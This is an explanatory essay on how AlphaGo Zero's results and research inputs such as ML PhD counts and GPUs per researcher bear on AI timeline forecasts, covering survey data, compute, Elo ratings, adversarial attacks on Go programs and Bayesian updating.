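# AlphaGo Zero, ML PhD counts and GPUs per researcher as evidence about AI timelines

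## The question and the evidence people bring to it

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when machines will reach a defined level of ability, usually being able to do any work people can do. They have no settled method. Some survey AI researchers, some extrapolate trends in computing power, and others compare AI with earlier technologies or reason from what a particular system has done. Two kinds of evidence come up often. One is a single striking result. A common example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The other is the amount of resources going into research, such as the number of people with doctorates in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) and the hardware they have to work with.

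Both the question and the evidence appear in Ben Pace's *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Pace was writing for people who worry that AI could destroy humanity, and who often ask one another for the year by which they give human-level AI a 50% probability. A typical reply is that the other person is "not updating enough on AlphaGo Zero", where updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. Another is that some person X puts the 50% point 30 years away, and that this should count heavily. Pace made up these replies to illustrate how people talk. He argued that the causal model behind the year matters more than the year itself, meaning a person's account of what drives progress in AI and how far it has left to go.

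He sketched a few candidates. Someone might have a view on whether the brain learns by back-propagation, the procedure that lets neural networks correct their errors, and therefore on whether current methods already contain the key insights. Someone else might use monkey brains, human brains and evolution to infer how hard intelligence is to build. Or someone might reason from resources, using the number of machine-learning PhDs that universities award each year and the amount of GPU (the kind of chip on which most AI research runs) available to the average PhD.

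Pace gave the resource story one line and no numbers, so this version and its figures are illustrative. Suppose universities graduate 1,000 machine-learning PhDs a year and each can use four GPUs. A year's cohort can then test ideas on 4,000 GPUs. If both figures double over five years, the later cohort can use 16,000. Some of the ideas work, the field moves faster, and the forecaster expects human-level AI once enough successful ideas have accumulated. Every step is open to challenge. The ideas that matter may come from a few dozen people, whatever the size of the cohort, and 16,000 GPUs split among many researchers may achieve less than the same number in one laboratory. But unlike someone who offers only a year, a forecaster with this story can name things that would change their date, such as a fall in enrolment or a chip shortage.

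### What the date is a date of

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level. Pace, who wrote LessWrong's reference page on the subject, uses the term more loosely, for discussion of how long various milestones will take, including ones as low as simulating a mouse-level intelligence. The usual milestone is human-level AI.

A forecast distribution contains much more than the 50% year that people tend to quote. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. For questions about dates, they collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a curve to them, and averaged the curves. The same averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would be able to outdo people at every task. *How should we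 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an essay from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gives a range in preference to a median, with full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The definition of the target matters even more. Grace and colleagues asked about two targets. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The 50% year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. That 69-year gap is about five times the 13 years by which the date for tasks had moved since the 2022 survey, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

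The gap already existed when Pace wrote. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, in which the forecast probability reached 50% after 45 years for all tasks and after 122 years for full automation. The gap persists in the newest round, from December 2024, for which a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for full automation.

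Nobody quite knows the reason. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also point out that respondents to the other question first had to consider several occupations one at a time, including truck driver and surgeon. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation". Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the year. Researchers who named a year for a given probability of high-level machine intelligence put the 50% point 17 years ahead, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years ahead.

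Other forecasters use different targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the target was machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that definition and still fail at almost a tenth of those tasks. Forecasters with different targets may therefore give dates as far apart as 2045 and 2100 without disagreeing, or disagree widely even though they both say 2060.

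### Arrival and takeoff

A timeline covers the period until AI reaches a target. Takeoff is the progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. *1.6 Takeoff*, a teaching text from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes possibilities ranging from gradual change over years to an explosion within days or weeks. Any of these speeds is compatible with any arrival date. Someone may expect human-level AI in 2035 and slow improvement for decades afterwards, or human-level AI in 2080 and AI far beyond any human the same month.

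Writers define "takeoff" differently. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In the book *Superintelligence*, takeoff starts only at human-level AI. A takeoff in Davidson's sense can therefore end before one in the book's sense begins.

Takeoff speed and arrival date are related. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary of the report, Davidson counts the work AI systems do before they reach human level, and finds that including it brings the arrival date closer. But evidence about takeoff speed can be weak evidence about the arrival date. If a program goes from beginner to champion at one game in a very short time, that might suggest AI can pass through the human range quickly once it gets there. It doesn't follow that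 AI will reach that range soon at everything else.

### Chips, operations and two uses of computing power

Resource arguments need some vocabulary from computing. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. It does thousands of small calculations at the same time, and because most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplications and additions that can run side by side, GPUs turned out to suit machine learning very well. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition, say, of two numbers with decimal points. (Confusingly, many people write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a chip's speed.)

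Training is the stage at which a system learns, as a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one system. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while ten thousand such chips running without interruption would need about 28 hours.

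Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, apart from the final training run. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 GPUs for 100 days, which is a million GPU-days, and the final run uses 300,000 of them. That leaves 700,000 for experiments, or 1,400 for each of 500 researchers. Pace's "amount of GPU available to the average PhD" refers to this compute per researcher. If the laboratory hires another 500 people and buys no chips, the figure halves, although most people would say that the laboratory now has more resources. A forecaster can't work out the experiment compute from the training compute of the finished system alone.

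Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets researchers reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute, a training run of 10^24 FLOP does what 4 × 10^24 would have done before, and forecasters call the larger figure effective compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Davidson's model assumes more effective compute means more intelligence. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute. That increase can come from any combination of better hardware and better algorithms, such as a hundredfold gain from each, or a thousandfold gain from hardware and a tenfold gain from algorithms.

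### What came out and what went in

AlphaGo Zero's play shows how well one system performed a task. ML PhD counts and GPUs per researcher measure the resources that go into AI research.

A capability result shows that something is possible. When a program beats the best human players at Go, that is strong evidence against any theory that put this decades away. But forecasters want to know about a different target, and the result doesn't show how far away that target is. Go has fixed rules, a board both players can see in full and a clear winner, and a lot of human work has none of these. When one person tells another to update more on such a result, they are really disagreeing about whether the method carries over. Laboratories also announce their successes and seldom their failed projects, so a forecaster who reacts to every headline is relying on a biased sample.

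Resource indicators come in every year, even without a breakthrough, and a forecaster can extend the trend. But they don't show how much human-level AI would require. Suppose the largest training run today takes 10^26 FLOP and effective compute grows tenfold every year. If human-level AI needs 10^35 FLOP, the median estimate that the Astral Codex Ten essay takes from an earlier model called Bio Anchors, the trend gets there in nine years. If it needs 10^30, the trend gets there in four. If no amount of compute is enough with present methods, the trend never gets there. The growth figures would be the same in all three cases, so a forecaster has to get the requirement from somewhere else, perhaps from biology or from capability results. Capability results can help because the performance of a system with a known amount of training compute is one point on the curve relating compute to performance.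 AlphaGo Zero's result is a point on the curve for Go.

Algorithmic progress does not fit neatly into either category. Grace and colleagues listed it as one of five inputs to AI progress, alongside researcher effort, cheaper computation, training data and funding. But researchers also produce it, using compute for experiments, so a forecaster who adds up PhDs and algorithmic gains as if they were separate may well be counting the same thing twice.

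### One date, two models

Pace mainly objects that people treat agreement on a date as agreement about how AI progress works. Suppose Ruth and Omar both give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. Ruth thinks progress depends on the total number of researchers and amount of hardware, while Omar thinks it depends on two or three deep insights that a very few researchers might have at any time. A worldwide chip shortage would push Ruth's date back ten years but barely change Omar's. If universities tripled their PhD numbers, Ruth's date would move closer, again with little effect on Omar's. The rest of their distributions probably differ too, with Ruth's concentrated around 2050 and Omar's spread thinly from next year to the next century. Ruth would advise a government trying to reduce the danger to watch chip sales, which Omar would consider a waste of time. Pace argues more generally that people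 with different models will often recommend contradictory strategies, however close their 50% dates are.

He does grant that when two very different models agree in many places, that is evidence that both capture something real. Agreement on the 50% year alone is not enough. Surveys don't help much here, because they mostly collect the years. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and 44% answered "Not much". That result doesn't show whether the 44% had the same reasons.

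Pace thinks people who disagree about timelines should each learn how the other sees the world before either changes their estimate. The new estimate may fall outside the range of the original two. In his example, someone who expects slow progress from a growing mass of average researchers accepts the other person's point that the very best researchers make big jumps of insight, and ends up with a shorter timeline than the person who made the point. He is most critical of people who adopt an expert's number without changing their own model, because they can then no longer notice when something doesn't fit.

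A bare date is still useful. Pace allows that a logistics team making a quick decision can skip the exchange of models. Dates also have an advantage he doesn't discuss, which seems bigger, in that anyone can check them against what happens. A rich causal story can't be refuted if it never commits to a year. It seems fair to ask a forecaster for both a date and a causal story, and for the story to yield some dates near enough to check.

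The first step in weighing this evidence is to establish what AlphaGo Zero achieved, whether it came early, and how far that should move a forecast. The next is to read the trend in training compute, count the researchers, and measure how much hardware each has. The last is to combine people and compute in one forecast, test which indicators cause progress, and check published forecasts against what happened.

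## Establishing what AlphaGo Zero achieved and whether it came early

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The board has 361 points, so no program can examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo went through four main versions. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. These three versions learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, describes the fourth, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human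 games.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the current board position and the seven before it, and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a number, v. The list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The number estimates who will win, from −1 (a certain loss for the player about to move) to 1 (a certain win). The network starts with random internal settings, so at first both outputs are uninformative.

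The search, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to look ahead by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For every move in the tree, it stores the probability P the network gave the move, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through it. On the way down the tree, it always takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). A move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried therefore gets a large bonus. After many visits, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there.

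In training, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 of these simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The visit counts then give a new set of move probabilities, written π. If three moves received 800, 600 and 200 visits, π gives them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. (The program draws its move from these probabilities for the first 30 moves of a game, to get some variety, and afterwards plays the most visited move.)

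The search probabilities π are usually much better than the network's first guess p, and the method depends on this. The program plays a game against itself, choosing every move by search. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and each position gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training pushes p towards π and the network's prediction of the outcome, v, towards z. The better network makes the next searches stronger, which makes the next games better, and this cycle repeats over millions of games.

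Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner. The term −π · log p multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's internal numbers, and c is a small constant (0.0001). This term penalises large values in θ, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

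Suppose that in the example above the network had given the three moves 20%, 50% and 30%, with v = 0.2, and that the player to move won. The error on the winner is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the mismatch on the moves is about 1.22. If training raises v to 0.8 and makes p equal to π, the error falls to 0.04 and the mismatch to 0.97. The mismatch can't go below 0.97 because the search divided its visits among three moves.

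DeepMind also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" only in the sense that its programmers gave it no human games and no advice on strategy. They did supply the rules, which let the program simulate any sequence of moves perfectly and score any finished game. They also matched the network's layout to the board's grid and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, which is not included in the three days of the published run.

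### Results, and how to read an Elo rating

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The smaller run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. The larger run used a network about twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 and has the highest rating.

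The ratings use the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger one's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which gives 50% for equal players, 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. (The methods section of the *Nature* paper prints a version with e in place of 10, which would give only 62% at 200 points. The paper's own gloss, that 200 points means 75%, fits the usual formula.)

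| Version | Best-known result | Human games in training | Hardware to play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat professionals 60–0, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

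The 327-point Elo gap between Zero and Master implies that Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 of 100. The 1,446-point gap between Zero and Lee implies odds of about 4,000 to 1, which a 100-game match could not confirm. A program that wins 97% of its games will win all 100 about one time in twenty, so the three-day version's 100–0 score against Lee shows, on its own, only that it was probably at least 600 points stronger than Lee.

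These ratings come from games at five seconds a move, nearly all between programs. DeepMind tied the scale to human play by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings from self-play alone are unrealistically high. Zero beat programs that had beaten the best humans, so the evidence that it is superhuman is indirect.

The network alone, playing its top-rated move without search, scored 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion, scored 89 points higher, so the network alone should win about 37% of games against it. Adding search raises the score by 2,130 points.

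Silver and colleagues also tested how much of the strength came from the design of the network. They trained four programs on the same two million self-play games from Zero. Two used the older convolutional design from AlphaGo Lee, and two used a residual design, borrowed from image recognition, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. In each pair, one program used separate networks to predict moves and the winner, and the other used a single network for both. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. Network design therefore accounted for a lot of the strength, and about half of that gain came from the design borrowed from image recognition. The experiment can't show what self-play contributed, because all four programs learned from the same self-play games.

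A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, at 54% against 49%. But AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training.

### Four TPUs to play, thousands to train

*AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), includes a chart of rated power consumption that falls from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a small fraction of that for Master and Zero. The chart covers only the hardware used to play a game, which for Zero was four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Estimating the resources behind the achievement from those four TPUs would give a figure about a thousand times too low.

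According to the published figures, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 a second. If a typical game lasted 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, it took 80 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. Meanwhile, 64 GPUs and 19 servers were training the network.

DeepMind gave a fuller account for AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years. A chart of training compute should use this larger kind of total.

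### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

A forecaster needs some idea of when a result was due before saying that it came early. In the essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Seoul match began, Miles Brundage asked how surprising AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui should have been. He argued that people should allow for how much hardware, data and effort went into such a result before calling it a leap.

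AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier Go programs. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, while Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, apart from one at Facebook with 64 GPUs. DeepMind's tests showed that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from an Elo of around 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. With a single GPU, it was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs before it. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games from an online Go server. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. Brundage still thought the result impressive. He concluded only that people should be somewhat less surprised by it, and that it showed how well the methods responded to more hardware.

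His adjustments give different results for AlphaGo Zero. It does better than its predecessors on playing hardware, using a twelfth of AlphaGo Lee's TPUs. But its training hardware needs a much larger correction than one based on the 280 GPUs, because producing its games took thousands of chips.

AlphaGo Zero needs no correction for human data, because it trained by self-play alone. Brundage knew that DeepMind meant to try this, and he wrote that success would be more impressive and should raise people's opinion of how general the methods were. Zero succeeded 19 months later. Brundage's judgment counts for more than praise after the event because he made it before he knew the outcome. But Zero still used data, which it generated with computing power (29 million games in its longer training run), so part of the correction for data has moved into the correction for hardware.

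AlphaGo Zero took about as much effort as earlier versions. The *Nature* paper has 17 authors, including Fan Hui, and the team had three earlier versions to build on. Brundage pointed out that the first AlphaGo relied partly on its developers' knowledge of Go, both in hand-made features and in the choice of training stages. Zero's code contains much less of this knowledge, but people who knew the game well still chose the design.

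Hardware doesn't explain everything, either. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimate that simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier method for Atari video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody ran the experiment, so this is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, no budget available in 2016 would have been enough without the new ideas.

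### What forecasters had expected

Brundage knew of no careful survey behind the common story that experts thought computer Go was ten years from beating the best humans, and he found people who had disagreed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had given a similar estimate to *Wired* magazine. But Michael Bowling, who had built a program that all but solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength as of 2011 and projected superhuman play in 2015, which Brundage counts as one year off.

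AlphaGo arrived a little late relative to Yamashita's line, although it is commonly described as early. Progress had slowed after 2011, so if Yamashita had redone his calculation in 2014, he would probably have predicted a later date, and a win in 2016 might then have looked a few years early. Programs improved quickly again just before AlphaGo appeared. Facebook's program gained two or three amateur grades in a few months, and Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks.

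Brundage took this as a reason to prefer extrapolation to gut feeling. He then extrapolated from the relation between GPUs and Elo in DeepMind's tests to the longer thinking time of the Seoul match, and estimated AlphaGo's rating at about 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won. Still, one trend line that was accurate to within a year and one short-range projection are only weak evidence for extrapolation, and other people may have made extrapolations that failed and were forgotten. None of these forecasts included a date for learning without human games, so there is no earlier estimate to compare Zero with.

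Progress in Go looks slow over a longer period, because programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and a later version beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. The early dates are uncertain because early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace instead relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a well-known Go program, and from a Go wiki.

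Grace's 30 years are the relevant figure for a forecaster who wants to know how long a field takes to get through the human range. Zero's 72 hours cover only its training. It went from random moves to superhuman play that quickly because people had already found the method, designed the network and bought the chips. Most of the 30 years passed at amateur level, though, and the last stretch was quick. AlphaGo Master came only 15 months after AlphaGo Fan and was rated 1,714 Elo points higher.

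### Whether Go jumped because it was neglected

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, debated how to interpret this in written conversations about takeoff speed published in late 2021. Christiano expects smooth progress wherever many people already spend heavily, because somebody will have found the easy improvements. He thinks progress in Go could jump because little had been invested in it before DeepMind. Yudkowsky thinks the jump is typical of how AI advances. He distrusts explanations fitted to a jump after it has happened, and he thinks a new idea could cause a similar jump in a heavily funded field.

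Brundage's figures support Christiano's view of the first AlphaGo. Go projects went from one or two people and a few dozen processors to a team of 15 to 20 and hundreds of GPUs. Work on smaller games suggests how that would produce a jump. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts how Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on the board game Hex and found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If a field raises its compute tenfold every five years, a newcomer who uses a hundred times as much will make ten years' worth of Elo gains at once. Hex is a much simpler game, so the numbers don't carry over to Go, but if Go follows the same pattern, a sudden increase in investment would look like a jump in progress.

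According to Brundage, a gathering of experts on game AI agreed about a year before AlphaGo appeared that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go, so this is not only hindsight. They gave no date or size for the jump, so Yudkowsky's complaint still partly holds.

The Elo ratings don't show a new jump with AlphaGo Zero, although it looks like a better case for Yudkowsky. DeepMind had already invested heavily in Go by 2017, and its next program was still stronger than its predecessors despite using no human games or hand-made features. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months from Fan to Lee (about 119 a month), 1,119 in the ten months from Lee to Master (about 112 a month), and 327 in the nine months from Master to Zero (about 36 a month). Progress slowed after DeepMind had invested heavily, as Christiano would expect. These are only three intervals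 between public appearances, which may not match the dates when DeepMind finished each program, so they shouldn't settle much. Elo also doesn't measure what was new about Zero, which was that a program could reach this level without human examples.

The disagreement matters for timelines because companies now spend enormous sums on general AI. If Christiano is right, a jump in a neglected game is poor evidence of a coming jump in general AI.

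### How quickly the cost fell

A result that only one company can afford is weaker evidence about a field than one that many groups can repeat. The cost of such a result in Go fell quickly.

Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with about eight times less compute. They start from an earlier estimate that AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so they multiply 4.4 by 700,000/390,000 and get roughly 8. Over a year, that means the compute required halved every four months. They warn that this progress was mostly one group's work over a short time and shouldn't be compared directly with slower trends that involve a whole research community.

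Hernandez and Brown's figure is also uncertain because they don't specify which version of AlphaGo Zero they mean. Silver and colleagues report in the 2017 AlphaZero paper that AlphaZero beat the three-day version 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, and that they did not try to match the much longer training of the 40-day version. If the compute total belongs to the 40-day run, the calculation compares the compute used to train a stronger program with the compute needed to match a weaker one, and so overstates the saving. The one-year gap is doubtful too, because it fits the 2018 journal version, while the 2017 paper appeared within months of AlphaGo Zero.

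KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, allows a cleaner comparison. Facebook had reproduced AlphaZero's approach in ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model, or 1.4 GPU-years. It did so with about a fiftieth of the GPU time, within two years of AlphaGo Zero.

Wu tried to find the sources of the saving by removing one technique at a time in two-day runs and measuring how much longer training took. Four of the techniques could work in other games. Varying the depth of search from move to move, so that the program plays more games for the same compute, sped up training by a factor of 1.37. A better way of exploring unlikely moves gave 1.25, letting the network use information from the whole board at once gave 1.60, and having it predict the opponent's reply gave 1.30. These four multiply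 to about 3.6. The other two are specific to Go. Predicting the final score and who ends up owning each point gave 1.65, and features such as whether a group is open to a standard capturing sequence gave 1.55, for a product of about 2.6. All six multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate some of the techniques, and that differences in engineering account for part of the rest.

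So a forecaster can't apply the factor of 50 to AI in general, since some of it came from knowledge of Go. OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's work describes a two-stage pattern in which a new capability first takes a lot of compute and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. Go fits that pattern well. But the best programs still used a lot of compute, because KataGo's developers kept training. By 2022 KataGo's strongest network had used over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the version that overtook ELF.

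### Opponents that beat the program and lose to amateurs

An Elo rating assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so a player who beats the champion will also beat everyone the champion beats. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this assumption fails badly for KataGo. They trained programs solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. These programs won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to amateurs.

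The main attack gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones. The adversary surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until the ring is one move from capture. More search helps only a little. With ten million simulated positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

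Wang and colleagues did not attack AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind never released. But KataGo trains in much the same way, and they note that another group's attack won 65% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero when the replica searched 800 positions per move. AlphaGo Zero seems likely to have had weaknesses of this kind too. The 100–0 and 89–11 results still establish superhuman play, but only against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

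The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and as of mid-2024 attacks could still beat all of them. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had been adding positions from the known attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training, using 8% as much compute as the defence had, brought the adversary's win rate from zero back to 92%. The second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new adversary trained with under 5% of the defender's compute still won 81% of games, although giving the defender more search weakened the attack. The third replaced the network with a different type, a vision transformer, which remained vulnerable to the ring attack.

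With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself has the same weaknesses as its opponent, so it may never see the positions that would expose them.

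## Deciding how far one result should move a forecast

By the end of 2017, AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go without learning from human games. A forecaster has to decide how much this should change the probability of human-level AI by a given year. One of Pace's imaginary speakers complains that another is "not updating enough on AlphaGo Zero", meaning that the other speaker has changed this probability too little. The forecaster can calculate the size of the change with Bayes' rule after supplying three numbers.

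### The update in odds form

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% probability is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

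Suppose that in early 2017 Nadia gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving early (by 2040) and a 70% chance of arriving later. She thinks the probability that a program will master Go without human games by the end of the year is 0.5 if AI is coming early and 0.3 if it is coming late. In October DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so her odds of early arrival rise from 0.43 to 0.71, and her probability rises from 30% to about 42%. If she had put the two probabilities at 0.33 and 0.3, the ratio would have been 1.1, and her 30% would have risen only to 32%.

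The effect on her 50% year depends on the rest of her distribution. Suppose she spreads the late 70% evenly from 2040 to 2110, at one percentage point a year. Her 50% year is then 2060. A ratio of 1.67 makes it ten years earlier, 2050, while a ratio of 1.1 makes it a year and a half earlier.

A year without a major result should also move a forecast. If 2017 had ended without such a program, the ratio would have been 0.5/0.7 and Nadia's probability would have fallen to about 23%. Someone who raises their probability after every announcement and never lowers it in between will end up with a date that is too early, even if each increase is small.

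The forecaster also has to describe the result precisely. "Some AI program does something remarkable in 2017" was nearly certain under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change the forecast. "A program beats the best Go programs without human games" is specific enough that it had a real chance of not happening. It helps to write down the result's probability under each hypothesis beforehand, because afterwards people tend to think their favourite theory made it likely.

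### Yudkowsky's case, premise by premise

The best-known attempt to draw a large conclusion from AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a short piece from October 2017 that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also published. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of a debate he had been having with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008. They disagreed about "foom", a rise in one AI system's abilities so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected growth to be spread across many companies that trade parts and knowledge.

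Yudkowsky put most weight on the role of human knowledge. People had built up opening sequences and tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age, but AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that accumulated knowledge of this kind would stop an AI from improving quickly in many fields at once, so he counted a case where the AI didn't need it as evidence against Hanson. It is true that AlphaGo Zero didn't need human knowledge of Go strategy, although it replaced human games with millions of its own.

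AlphaGo Zero also had a simpler design, with one network instead of two. Hanson had doubted that what he and Yudkowsky called "architecture" matters much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. DeepMind's comparison supports Yudkowsky on this point, because network design made a difference of over 1,000 Elo points.

Yudkowsky also thought it significant that one laboratory was so far ahead. Hanson thought that fitting AI to a new field takes many components that other companies develop and sell, but AlphaGo Zero had few components. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both. DeepMind's lead looks like his weakest premise. One of those existing ideas, the residual network, came from other people's work on image recognition, which is the sort of borrowing Hanson expected. Outsiders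 also caught up, and within two years KataGo had overtaken Facebook's reproduction of the method on far less hardware.

Yudkowsky's remaining premise was that Go programs had improved quickly. In two years they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that the contest no longer interested anyone. Most of his case for foom had rested on AI that improves itself, and Go programs had advanced this fast without any self-improvement. Their progress looks less impressive if one also counts the decades they had spent at amateur level.

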